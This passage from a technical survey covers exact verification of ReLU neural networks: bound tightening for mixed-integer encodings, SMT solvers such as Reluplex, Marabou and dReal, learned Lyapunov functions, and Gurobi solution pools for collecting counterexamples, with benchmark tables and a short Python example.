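Fischetti and Jo made an early measurement of how much tighter bounds help. They solved two mixed-integer programs for each neuron, with a limit of five minutes per bound, and then searched for small changes to an image that made a digit classifier choose a particular wrong digit. With the tighter bounds, the share of searches that finished within 300 seconds rose from 7% to 67% on a network with 70 ReLUs. On a network with 54 ReLUs, it rose from 24% to 98%, and the average time fell from 263 to 44 seconds. These times exclude the time spent computing the bounds, but the bounds held for every possible image, so Fischetti and Jo could save and reuse them.

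Bounds that hold for every picture can be reused, but they are looser than bounds for the small set of pictures around a given one. Tjeng and colleagues spent an hour computing reusable bounds, and using them raised the average solving time per picture from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Computing new bounds for each picture took only about two seconds longer than adapting the reusable ones.

*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods more systematically, using 96 trained digit classifiers. Bounds from linear programs were usually close to the exact ones, but in the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, they were twice as large. In verification tests, exact bounds led to the most problems solved to proven optimality and worked best on the deepest networks. Linear programming bounds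 did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum, and the paper recommends them as a rule of thumb. On shallow networks, even a single limit for each whole layer, which is cruder than interval arithmetic, worked as well as the other bounds. The verification tests used only one network per layout and ten pictures for each.

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, tested 1,080 networks with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers. Compared with interval arithmetic, linear programs cut the average distance between l and u roughly in half and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, the tighter set reduced solving time by 43% on average. However, it barely increased the number of problems solved within the 300-second limit.

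Plate and colleagues also shrank the bounds without solving any programs for individual neurons. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. By choosing the constants well, they reduced l and u in the hidden layers about as much as linear programming did. But the relaxation's bound on the output stayed the same, as it must, because rescaling a neuron only rescales its triangle. Small constants can still help with rounding errors.

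Sosnin and Tsay measured both sides of the trade-off on neural networks that steer a simulated system. They asked how far the system could move in a given direction within four time steps, so the program had to link several copies of the network. The table shows their results for 100 networks, each with six layers of ten neurons, with a one-hour limit per problem. The average solving times include only problems that every method solved.

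| Bounds from | Time to compute bounds (s) | Solving time (s) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.4 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Mixed-integer programs, layer by layer | 1.7 | 809 | 76 |
| Linear programs | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

For a single question, linear programs take much less total time than exact bounds. Exact bounds become faster overall from the third question about the same network and starting states, because they don't need to be recomputed. Part of their advantage is specific to this task, since exact bounds on the final state already answer much of the question. On networks with one layer of 60 neurons, every method solved all 100 problems. Interval arithmetic took 63 seconds in total, linear programs 47 and exact bounds 439.

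Saved bounds can't be reused after retraining, so in counterexample-guided training, bounds that take a lot of computation are worth computing only if the user runs several verification queries on the same network within a round.

### Neurons with several inputs

Even exact values of l and u do not make the big-M relaxation as tight as it could be. The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU with one input, but most neurons have many inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), where x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1. The value of x1 + x2 − 1.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the encoding's upper limits are h ≤ 0.5·z and h ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5·z. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the neuron outputs 0 because the ReLU's argument is −0.5, but with z = 0.5 both limits allow h = 0.25.

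Any linear relaxation has to allow averages of valid points. At x1 = x2 = 0.5 it must therefore allow h = 0.25, the average of the output 0 at (0, 0) and the output 0.5 at (1, 1). The tightest relaxation allows only h = 0 at (1, 0), because that point is a corner of the input square and not an average of other inputs. The big-M limits depend on the inputs only through the sum, which is −0.5 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so they also allow h = 0.25 at (1, 0).

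The error can be much larger with more inputs. A neuron that adds ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, outputs 0 when five inputs are 1 and five are −1, but the relaxation allows 5.

Anderson and colleagues worked out all the missing inequalities. For input i, let lo_i be the end of its range at which w_i·x_i is smallest, and hi_i the end at which it is largest. For every subset S of the inputs, the neuron's output satisfies

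h ≤ Σ_(i in S) w_i·(x_i − lo_i·(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_(i not in S) w_i·hi_i)·z.

If S contains all the inputs, this is the familiar limit h ≤ a − l·(1 − z), and if S is empty, it is h ≤ u·z. The other subsets give new limits. In the example, the subset containing only x2 gives h ≤ x2 − 0.5·z. At (1, 0) this becomes h ≤ −0.5·z, and since h cannot be negative, both z and h must be 0.

A neuron with n inputs has 2^n such inequalities, too many to list. Anderson and colleagues therefore start with the big-M encoding and add the others only when the relaxation's current solution violates one. A separation routine finds the worst violation without trying every subset, in time proportional to the number of inputs. Each input contributes w_i·(x_i − lo_i·(1 − z)) if it is in S and w_i·hi_i·z if it is not, so the routine picks the smaller term for each input. In the example, with z = 0.5, x1 contributes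 1 or 0.5 and x2 contributes 0 or 0.5. The routine picks 0.5 and 0, adds b·z = −0.75, and gets the limit h ≤ −0.25. The current value h = 0.25 exceeds this limit, so the solver adds the inequality and solves the relaxation again. If h had met this limit, it would have met all the others too.

An "extended" formulation is equally tight and needs no such routine, but it gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. A layer of 100 neurons that follows another layer of 100 then has 10,100 continuous variables instead of 100.

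Anderson and colleagues compared the formulations on two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs, using 100 pictures each and a 30-minute limit. The second network's training included a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73%.

| Formulation | First network, average time (s) | Second network, average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new inequalities | 174 | 9 |
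| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |
| Extended | 890 | 1,120 |

The new inequalities made the search 7 times faster on the first network and 47 times faster on the second. These tests used one small layout and an old version of Gurobi (7.5.2), so the advantage over the solver's own cuts may differ now.

### Later formulations and cuts

In 2021, Tsay and three co-workers introduced a formulation between big-M and the extended one. It divides a neuron's inputs into P groups, sums each group, and applies the extended formulation to the P partial sums. With one group, the relaxation is as tight as big-M, and with one group per input it is the extended formulation. Sosnin and Tsay used this formulation in the linear programs that compute the bounds. On the six-layer networks, using four groups increased the time to compute the bounds from 9 to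 85 seconds, but it reduced the solving time from 423 to 272 seconds and raised the number of problems solved from 86 to 96.

Relaxing each neuron as tightly as possible still leaves the relaxation of the whole network loose. In the three-neuron example, every neuron has one input, so its triangle is the tightest possible, but the first bound is 1.83 instead of 1.5. Only a constraint that links several neurons, like the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + h3 in the hand calculation, can close this gap.

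Recent work looks for such cuts automatically. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes an earlier method that gives the verification problem to a mixed-integer solver and uses the solver's cuts in a specialized verifier. This helped greatly on many problems, but only when the solver happened to find relevant cuts. The 2025 method instead derives cuts from the verifier's search. For example, if the search has shown that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 7 both on, then z3 + z7 ≤ 1 holds for every remaining counterexample, and the verifier can use this constraint in other branches.

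A tighter relaxation does not always make the problem easier to solve. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output only on or off. Other researchers had derived the tightest constraints for single neurons in these networks, and later for pairs. The pair constraints improved the relaxation's bound but did little to help the solver finish. Kim and Luedtke instead work forward one layer at a time, solving small integer programs to find neurons that never change state and inequalities that every reachable output of the layer satisfies. These programs are easy to solve because they cover a single layer and contain no big-M constraints. With the resulting inequalities, the solver could verify the networks against larger input changes within the time limit than earlier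 integer programming methods could.

The plain encoding remains common for ordinary ReLU networks. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, attributes this to the encoding's simplicity and uses it with bounds from interval arithmetic.

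## How SMT solvers decide the same question

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula that joins arithmetic statements with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. To verify a network, the user encodes the network, the input set and the negation of the rule as one formula, so any solution contains a counterexample. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes this as one of the two most popular approaches to verification.

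### Logical choices and arithmetic

The logical half of the solver works only with true and false. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives the example "(p or q) and (not p or not r)". The solver might try p = true, which forces r to be false, and then set q to true. If a choice makes some part of the formula false, the solver goes back and tries the other value.

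In an SMT problem, each true-or-false variable stands for an arithmetic statement, such as x ≥ 0. The solver's logical part picks a set of these statements, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the solver adds a "conflict clause", which forbids that combination for the rest of the search.

A plain encoding of a ReLU with sum a and output h is "either a ≥ 0 and h = a, or a ≤ 0 and h = 0". Suppose the question is whether the three-neuron network can output more than 0.8. If the solver tries neurons 1 and 2 both on, the arithmetic procedure receives x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. Then x = 0 and y = −h3, which cannot exceed 0.8. The conflict clause "neurons 1 and 2 are not both on" removes two of the eight conceivable activation patterns.

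Unlike the big-M encoding, this encoding doesn't connect a neuron's sum to its output until the solver has chosen the neuron's state, so until then h1 could be any number. The LP relaxation proved the rule y ≤ 2 without splitting, but the plain SMT encoding can't prove it without choosing states. With n ReLUs, the solver may have to go through 2^n combinations of states. Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice, which makes the encoding usable only for very small networks.

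### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues avoided most of these splits by building ReLU handling into the arithmetic procedure. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. Simplex keeps a table of equations and stores a current value and bounds for every variable. Each equation expresses the variable on its left in terms of variables on its right. An "update" changes the value of a right-hand variable and recalculates the left-hand variables. A "pivot" rearranges an equation so that its left-hand variable moves to the right, where an update can change it.

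During the search, values may lie outside their bounds, although the equations always hold. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output disagree with its sum for a while and repairs the pair later. For the three-neuron network, with sums a1, a2 and a3, the table starts as

- a1 = x, a2 = −x, a3 = x − 1
- y = h1 + 1.5·h2 − h3

The rule is y ≤ 0.8. The solver searches for an input with y ≥ 0.9, using a generous margin of 0.1 to keep the numbers round.

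| Step | x | a1, a2, a3 | h1, h2, h3 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| Pivot y with h1, set y to 0.9 | 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | h1 should be ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Pivot a1 with x, set a1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9, −0.9, −0.1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | none |

All three pairs now agree, so x = 0.9 is a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting.

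Repairs alone don't always work. If the limit is raised to 1.2 and the solver looks for y ≥ 1.3, the same steps give h1 = 1.3 and x = 1.3, but a3 = 0.3 while h3 is still 0. Setting h3 to 0.3 raises h1 to 1.6, because y has to stay at 1.3. Then x has to rise to 1.6, a3 becomes 0.6, and h3 is wrong again. These repairs could go on forever, since the network's output is flat at 1 in this range. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and pivots it makes for each pair and splits when the count reaches 5, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Here the first pair reaches it when x moves to 2.2, which is also outside the allowed range.

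The split on neuron 1 creates two cases:

- **Off:** x ≤ 0, so −x ≥ 0 and neuron 2 is on, while x − 1 is negative and neuron 3 is off. This leaves y = −1.5x, and simplex finds x = −0.867, where y = 1.3.
- **On:** x ≥ 0, so neuron 2 is off and y = x − h3. Since h3 is never negative, y ≥ 1.3 requires x ≥ 1.3. Neuron 3 is then on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.3.

One split was enough because the new bound on x determined the state of the other neurons. Reluplex tightens bounds like this throughout the search, deriving them from the required output as well as the allowed inputs. On the collision avoidance networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When tightening exposes a contradiction, the solver traces its cause. If the fifth of eight splits caused it, the solver can undo the last three immediately.

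General SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions. Reluplex uses ordinary rounded numbers, because exact calculation is at least ten times slower and a large network can need millions of pivots. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the table if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure does not guarantee a correct answer.

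### Results on the collision avoidance networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple questions of the form "can this output reach this value?" and set a four-hour time limit. The correct answer to all eight was yes.

| Solver | Questions solved | Time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 and Z3 | 0 | none solved |
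| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was fast when it needed no splits and timed out otherwise. These timeouts are weak evidence against mixed-integer programming today, because the test was small and later work, including that of Tjeng and colleagues, showed how much the result depends on the bounds.

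Real safety rules took Reluplex much longer. Proving the third of the ten rules, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, took about 11 minutes per network. The first rule limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks in 4.6 days total and ran out of time on the other four. Larger input sets also took longer to check. Proving that one network's advice stayed the same around a given input took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for changes of up to 0.05, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

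Under the eighth rule, when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left", the network must either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that broke the rule. On that input, the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would fix the discrepancy.

### Marabou and its relatives

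Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which another procedure, DeepSoI, has replaced Reluplex as the default. DeepSoI uses the same kind of relaxation as a mixed-integer solver. It adds up the errors in the ReLUs' outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero with a partly random search. For example, the first relaxation in the hand calculation had its maximum at x = 1, with h1 = 4/3 and h2 = 1/3. The correct outputs are 1 and 0, so the total error is 2/3. If the total is zero, the real network would produce the same values. If the search fails, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

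Marabou also runs linear bound propagation each time it reaches a new case. Users with a Gurobi licence can choose a mode in which Marabou tightens the bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues added this mode because the two solvers can do well on different problems.

Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition and scored highest among the tools that run without a graphics processor. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it again, still running on CPUs. Marabou is not among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks.

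Researchers are still developing SMT-style verifiers, partly to produce proofs that other software can check. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a modern solver for true-or-false problems. When Marabou proves that a case contains no counterexample, PICID builds a conflict clause from only the splits the proof needed, because a shorter clause rules out more of the remaining cases. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, has a similar design but adds faster bounding methods. Isac and colleagues tested the tools on 180 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 90 minutes each and proof production switched on.

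| Tool | Counterexamples found | Rules proved | Average time on the proofs all tools completed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 40 | 87 | 366 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 226 |
| PICID on 16 processor cores | 45 | 110 | 128 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 49 |

In a preliminary test, cvc5, a current general-purpose SMT solver, solved none of the ACAS Xu questions within two hours. General solvers still struggle with these networks eight years after the same group's first comparison.

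Conflict clauses can also carry over from one question to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses them when the next question is about the same network with a smaller input set or stricter output conditions, because any combination that was impossible before is still impossible. Like saved bounds, the clauses are no longer valid once retraining changes the weights.

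### Smooth functions and answers with a tolerance

Some networks use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and models of physical systems often contain sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide every formula that includes the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the problem becomes solvable if the variables have bounded ranges and one of the two answers may be slightly wrong. The user picks a small tolerance δ, and the solver returns one of these answers:

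- "unsat": the formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": the formula has a solution if every equation or inequality may be off by up to δ.

An "unsat" answer is exact and proves that no counterexample exists, but a "δ-sat" answer may come with a spurious counterexample. The three-neuron network's highest output is 1.5, so no input gives y ≥ 1.501. With δ = 0.01, the solver may return x = −1, because the output there is 1.5, which is above the relaxed threshold of 1.491. It can also answer "unsat", since the definition allows either answer when both are true. Running the network on the returned point shows whether the violation is real.

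The solver dReal applies this theory with a method called branch and prune. It computes the range of each expression over a box of inputs, discards any part of the box that cannot contain a solution, and splits what remains. Edwards and colleagues give an example that amounts to a tiny network with two tanh neurons:

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 1.5

Suppose the question is whether g is ever negative for x between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on g for each range of x.

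| Range of x | Lower bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1.75 | split |
| 1 to 2 | 0.54 | discard |
| 0 to 1 | −0.78 | split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.11 | discard |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.02 | split |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.36 | discard |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.12 | discard |

Nothing remains, so g is never negative in this range. If the solver shrinks a box to a preset size and still can't discard it, it returns "δ-sat". The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

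Spurious counterexamples do little harm in training. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) point out in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* that these counterexamples become extra training points, and that an "unsat" answer is still a proof. They trained networks to define a boundary between a system's starting states and its unsafe states that the system can never cross. With δ set to one millionth, dReal needed at most 0.04 seconds in total to check the networks for each of four systems with two or three variables.

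A tolerance causes more trouble when a function has to be close to zero. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar problem in the verification competition. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the specification, so one tool could prove a rule, another could "refute" it, and both could be counted correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to lie exactly within the allowed set. A counterexample whose output misses its condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points but no longer overrules another tool's proof.

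### Checking a learned Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system an energy-like value. The value is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the system moves. If such a function exists, the system is stable, meaning that states near the equilibrium converge to it. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trains a small network to be a Lyapunov function and checks it with Z3, an SMT solver that handles polynomials exactly.

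One of their systems has two variables. The first, x, changes at the rate −x + xy, and the second, y, at the rate −y. The aim is to prove stability within 100 units of the origin. The network computes two weighted sums of x and y, squares them and adds the results. One function it can represent is V = x² + y², which changes at the rate

2x·(−x + xy) + 2y·(−y) = 2x²(y − 1) − 2y².

At x = 3 and y = 2 this rate is 18 − 8 = 10, so V is rising and the point is a counterexample. Giving y more weight solves the problem. The function V = x² + 2,500y² changes at the rate 2x²(y − 1) − 5,000y². Since y − 1 is never more than y²/4, the rate is at most y²(x²/2 − 5,000), which is negative inside the circle whenever y is not zero. If y = 0, the rate is −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

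The solver has to settle such questions without a human finding the right inequality. The full condition is that at every state except the equilibrium, V is positive and its rate of change is negative. It fails if at some such state V is zero or less, or its rate of change is zero or more. Abate and colleagues check for these two failures with separate queries. A solution to either query is a counterexample, and if neither has a solution, V is a Lyapunov function.

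In the example run, Z3 found a counterexample for each of the first two networks, then proved the third correct. In the timing tests, a network with two hidden neurons took 3.7 seconds at this radius, and one with 200 took about two minutes. Four of the five networks with two hidden layers exceeded the limits on time or rounds.

Because Z3 is exact for polynomials, its counterexamples are always real and the proof covers the area right up to the equilibrium. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) runs a similar loop with dReal, which can handle sines and other smooth functions. However, dReal checks conditions only to within a tolerance, which fails near the equilibrium because V is close to zero there. A fixed margin fails for the same reason. The method therefore leaves out a small region around the equilibrium and proves a weaker form of stability. On four polynomial systems, Abate and colleagues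 used Z3 to prove stability out to distances between 100 and 1,000, while the dReal-based method ran out of time beyond a distance of 1. The comparison favours Z3 because all four systems are polynomial, and Z3 cannot handle systems that contain sines or exponentials.

### SMT and mixed-integer programming compared

For ReLU networks, SMT and mixed-integer solvers both split on whether neurons are on or off, use linear programming to rule out cases, and depend on tight bounds. The underlying problem is NP-complete, and both can take exponential time in the worst case. They differ mainly in the questions they can answer and the functions they accept.

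| | SMT solvers | Mixed-integer solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | a counterexample, or proof that none exists | the same, or the largest violation |
| "And", "or" and "if" in a rule | written directly in general solvers | need extra binary variables |
| Smooth functions | polynomials in Z3; sines, exponentials and others in dReal | need an approximation or relaxation in a linear program |
| Strict inequalities | exact in solvers such as Z3 | need a margin |
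| Arithmetic | exact in solvers such as Z3; rounded in Reluplex and Marabou | rounded, with a tolerance |

The difference between finding any counterexample and finding the worst one matters most for retraining. In the example, Reluplex stopped at x = 0.9, where the violation is 0.1, while the mixed-integer program found the worst point, x = −1, where it is 0.7. An SMT solver can approach the worst violation by repeating the query with different thresholds. If the highest output is known to lie between 0.9 and 3.5, each answer can halve that range, and 12 queries locate the maximum to within 0.001, whereas a mixed-integer solver needs only one search. To get a different counterexample, not necessarily a worse one, the user can add a condition that excludes the first and run the solver again.

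SMT solvers have an advantage when a rule has a complicated logical structure. Xie and colleagues consider a car that must slow down whenever a stop sign is in view. Nobody can define a stop sign pixel by pixel, so they train a second network to recognize one. The rule becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first must output a command to slow down". They combine both networks in one formula and check such rules with Marabou. The result is only as reliable as the second network, which can misidentify stop signs.

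Specialized verifiers lack some of this flexibility. PICID can't yet handle "or" conditions directly, so Isac and colleagues split each question about a digit classifier into nine, one for each wrong digit. A mixed-integer program can cover all nine at once with extra binary variables.

The choice of solver therefore depends largely on the network and the system around it. Edwards and colleagues use SMT solvers for smooth functions and note that Gurobi can certify functions represented by ReLU networks. Some recent methods use neither kind of solver to generate training points. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains a controller together with its Lyapunov function, describes both kinds as computationally demanding and finds its counterexamples with a gradient attack.

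## Getting several counterexamples from one Gurobi call

A mixed-integer solver often finds several counterexamples before the worst one. In the hand calculation, it found x = 1, where y = 1, before x = −1, where y = 1.5. Gurobi stores such solutions in a "solution pool" and can search for more on request, so a single call can supply several training points. However, Gurobi distinguishes solutions mainly by their integer variables, which in a ReLU encoding are the on/off states of the neurons. A pool can therefore contain the same input twice, and it can hold only one point from a long range of failing inputs.

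### The three search modes

The parameter PoolSearchMode controls how Gurobi looks for additional solutions. Gurobi's *PoolSearchMode* warns that the cost of solving rises with the mode number.

| Mode | Search | Contents of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | stops after proving one solution optimal | solutions found along the way |
| 1 | continues until it has the requested number | extra solutions of any quality |
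| 2 | continues systematically | the n best solutions |

In mode 0, the extra solutions are ones Gurobi happens to find while searching for the optimal one. Gurobi's *Solution Pool* explains that a second run with different settings may return other solutions, or only the optimal one. Dai and colleagues train on these extra counterexamples as well as the worst one.

*Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Röber and Birbil, 2022) uses the mode 0 pool for a related task. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a person's data that would change a model's decision, for example from "bad credit risk" to "good". The solver looks for the smallest such change, and the larger changes it finds along the way serve as alternative explanations. Finding these alternatives takes no extra computing time, but Maragno and colleagues acknowledge that they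 cannot control how much the alternatives differ. Their software accepts ReLU networks, although their main comparison of several explanations per person used logistic regression, a much simpler model.

A user can also add to the incidental solutions with little extra computation by running the network on the input from each LP relaxation. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) finds that these inputs work better in practice than random ones. In the hand calculation, the three relaxations had their maxima at x = 1, x = −1 and x = 1, which gives two different counterexamples.

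PoolSolutions is the main parameter for the size of the pool and defaults to 10. Gurobi's *PoolSolutions* describes it as a storage limit in mode 0 and a target for the search in modes 1 and 2, where larger values slow the solver down. PoolGap discards solutions worse than the best one by more than a given fraction, with no limit by default. After the run, the solutions in the pool are ordered from best to worst, and SolCount gives their number.

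In Gurobi's example of these parameters, the solver minimizes an objective and finds solutions with values of 100, 110, 120 and 130. Setting PoolSolutions to 3 or PoolGap to 0.2 would drop the solution with value 130. In mode 2, setting PoolGap is typically much faster than collecting ten solutions and deleting the poor ones afterwards, because the solver can skip any branch that cannot produce a good enough solution.

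### Code for the three-neuron network

The following Python program builds the encoding from the hand calculation, requests up to ten solutions and runs the network on each of them.

```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

def network(x):
    return max(x, 0) + 1.5 * max(-x, 0) - max(x - 1, 0)

def add_relu(m, a, low, up):
    h = m.addVar()                    # at least 0 by default
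    z = m.addVar(vtype=GRB.BINARY)
    m.addConstr(h >= a)
    m.addConstr(h <= up * z)
    m.addConstr(h <= a - low * (1 - z))
    return h

m = gp.Model()
x = m.addVar(lb=-1, ub=2)
h1 = add_relu(m, x, -1, 2)
h2 = add_relu(m, -x, -2, 1)
h3 = add_relu(m, x - 1, -2, 1)
y = h1 + 1.5 * h2 - h3

m.addConstr(y >= 0.8)                 # keep harmless inputs out
m.setObjective(y, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
m.Params.PoolSearchMode = 2
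m.Params.PoolSolutions = 10
m.Params.MIPGap = 0
m.optimize()

found = set()
for k in range(m.SolCount):
    m.Params.SolutionNumber = k
    point = x.PoolNX
    if network(point) > 0.8:          # recheck on the real network
        found.add(round(point, 6))
```

The constraint y ≥ 0.8 is needed because nothing else limits the pool to counterexamples once the solver has found the best solution. Without it, the pool would contain two more solutions, both at the harmless input x = 0. The sums of neurons 1 and 2 are both zero there, so the encoding allows the neurons to be both "on" or both "off".

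The recheck removes points that satisfy the constraints only because of the solver's tolerances. It also removes any input with y exactly 0.8, which the constraint allows. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) takes similar precautions in experiments with ReLU networks and Gurobi. It requires the new class to win by at least 0.0001, sets the solver's constraint and integer tolerances to 10⁻⁸, and runs the original model on every input the solver returns.

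### The pool for the three-neuron network

Gurobi can find only three activation patterns in which y reaches 0.8, although the program asks for ten solutions.

| Neurons that are on | Inputs with y ≥ 0.8 | Solution in the pool | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to −0.533 | x = −1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | x = 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 to 2 | any x from 1 to 2 | 1 |

The second and third solutions may both be x = 1. At that input, the sum of neuron 3 is zero, so its binary variable can be 0 or 1. The solver could also return x = 2 for the third pattern, because y is 1 throughout that range and all points in it have the same objective value. The set in the code removes any duplicate, leaving two or three training points.

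With a PoolGap of 0.2, Gurobi would discard both of the milder solutions, since the limit would be 1.2, which is 20% below 1.5. The retraining data would then include no point from the range 0.8 to 2, which makes up 72% of all the failing inputs. A PoolGap of 0.35 would keep both solutions.

The right PoolGap also depends on how the user writes the objective. The outputs 1.5 and 1 differ by a third of the larger value. If the objective were the violation, y − 0.8, the values would be 0.7 and 0.2, which differ by 71% of the larger value, and a PoolGap of 0.35 would discard the milder solutions again. Adding the smallest violation of interest as a constraint avoids this problem.

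### When two solutions count as equivalent

A program with continuous variables usually has infinitely many solutions. In the example, every x from −1 to −0.533 is a counterexample, and a pool that treated them all as different could fill up with near-copies of x = −1. Gurobi therefore discards a solution if it is equivalent to one already in the pool. Two solutions are equivalent if either of these conditions holds:

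- In the presolved program, all integer variables have the same values, and so do any continuous variables in two special kinds of constraint (SOS and bilinear).
- In the original program, all variables have the same values.

The "presolved program" is the simplified version that Gurobi creates before the search by tightening bounds and removing or combining variables. The big-M encoding uses neither of the special constraints, so the first condition compares only binary variables. The pool therefore contains roughly one counterexample per activation pattern, however many inputs the corresponding linear piece contains. This is normally the worst counterexample in the piece, because the solver maximizes the violation over the continuous variables once it has fixed the binary ones.

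This is only roughly true because Gurobi compares the integer variables of the presolved program. Gurobi's *Question about solution pool* confirms that two solutions in a pool can have identical binary values in the original program. It suggests either asking for a larger pool and filtering it afterwards, or turning presolve off, which keeps all the original binary variables but is likely to slow the solver down. An older page, Gurobi's *Subtleties and Limitations*, describes the comparison without mentioning presolve, which could give the impression that every solution must have its own activation pattern.

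Indicator constraints, which Fischetti and Jo used for their ReLU encoding, have caused such duplicates. Quan's *Unexpected identical solutions in solutions pool* reported identical solutions from Gurobi 9.0.3 for a small program with the constraint "if a = 0, then b ≥ 1". Replacing b ≥ 1 with b = 1, which is equivalent because b was binary, removed the duplicates. Gurobi's staff traced the problem to presolve and said they would try to fix it. Filtering solutions by input value keeps such duplicates out of a training loop in any Gurobi version.

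Users can make the comparison coarser with PoolIgnore, an attribute of individual variables. According to Gurobi's *PoolIgnore*, if several solutions differ only in variables whose PoolIgnore is 1, the pool keeps only the one with the best objective. Setting it to 1 for neuron 3's variables and for x should leave two solutions in the example, one with neuron 2 on and one with neuron 1 on. In a deep network, a user could set it for the later layers and get at most one counterexample for each pattern of the first layer. This may be useful if differences between the later layers' patterns don't matter for training.

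This attribute does not shorten the search. Austin, in *PoolSearchMode with auxiliary variables (extended formulations)*, tested it on a program with 20 variables of interest, which all had to be zero, and 20 free auxiliary variables. Although only one solution was of interest, Gurobi examined more than 2 million branch-and-bound nodes because the auxiliary variables allowed 2^20 combinations. A Gurobi developer confirmed that version 9.5 removed solutions that differed only in the auxiliary variables from the pool, but did not prune them from the search.

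### How one search tree produces many solutions

The one-tree algorithm, a standard method for collecting the best solutions, dates from 2007. The solver CPLEX uses it, and Gurobi describes its modes 1 and 2 in similar terms, as a search that continues after finding the optimal solution. *Comparing Algorithms for Generating Multiple Solutions for Mixed Integer Programming Problems* (van der Leeden, 2022) describes the method in two phases.

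The first phase is ordinary branch and bound, except that the solver stores the nodes (the subproblems created by splitting) where it stopped instead of discarding them. The second phase splits the stored nodes further, even where the relaxation already has whole-number values. It drops a node only if the node has no solution or its bound is too far below the optimum, and it continues until the pool is full or no nodes remain.

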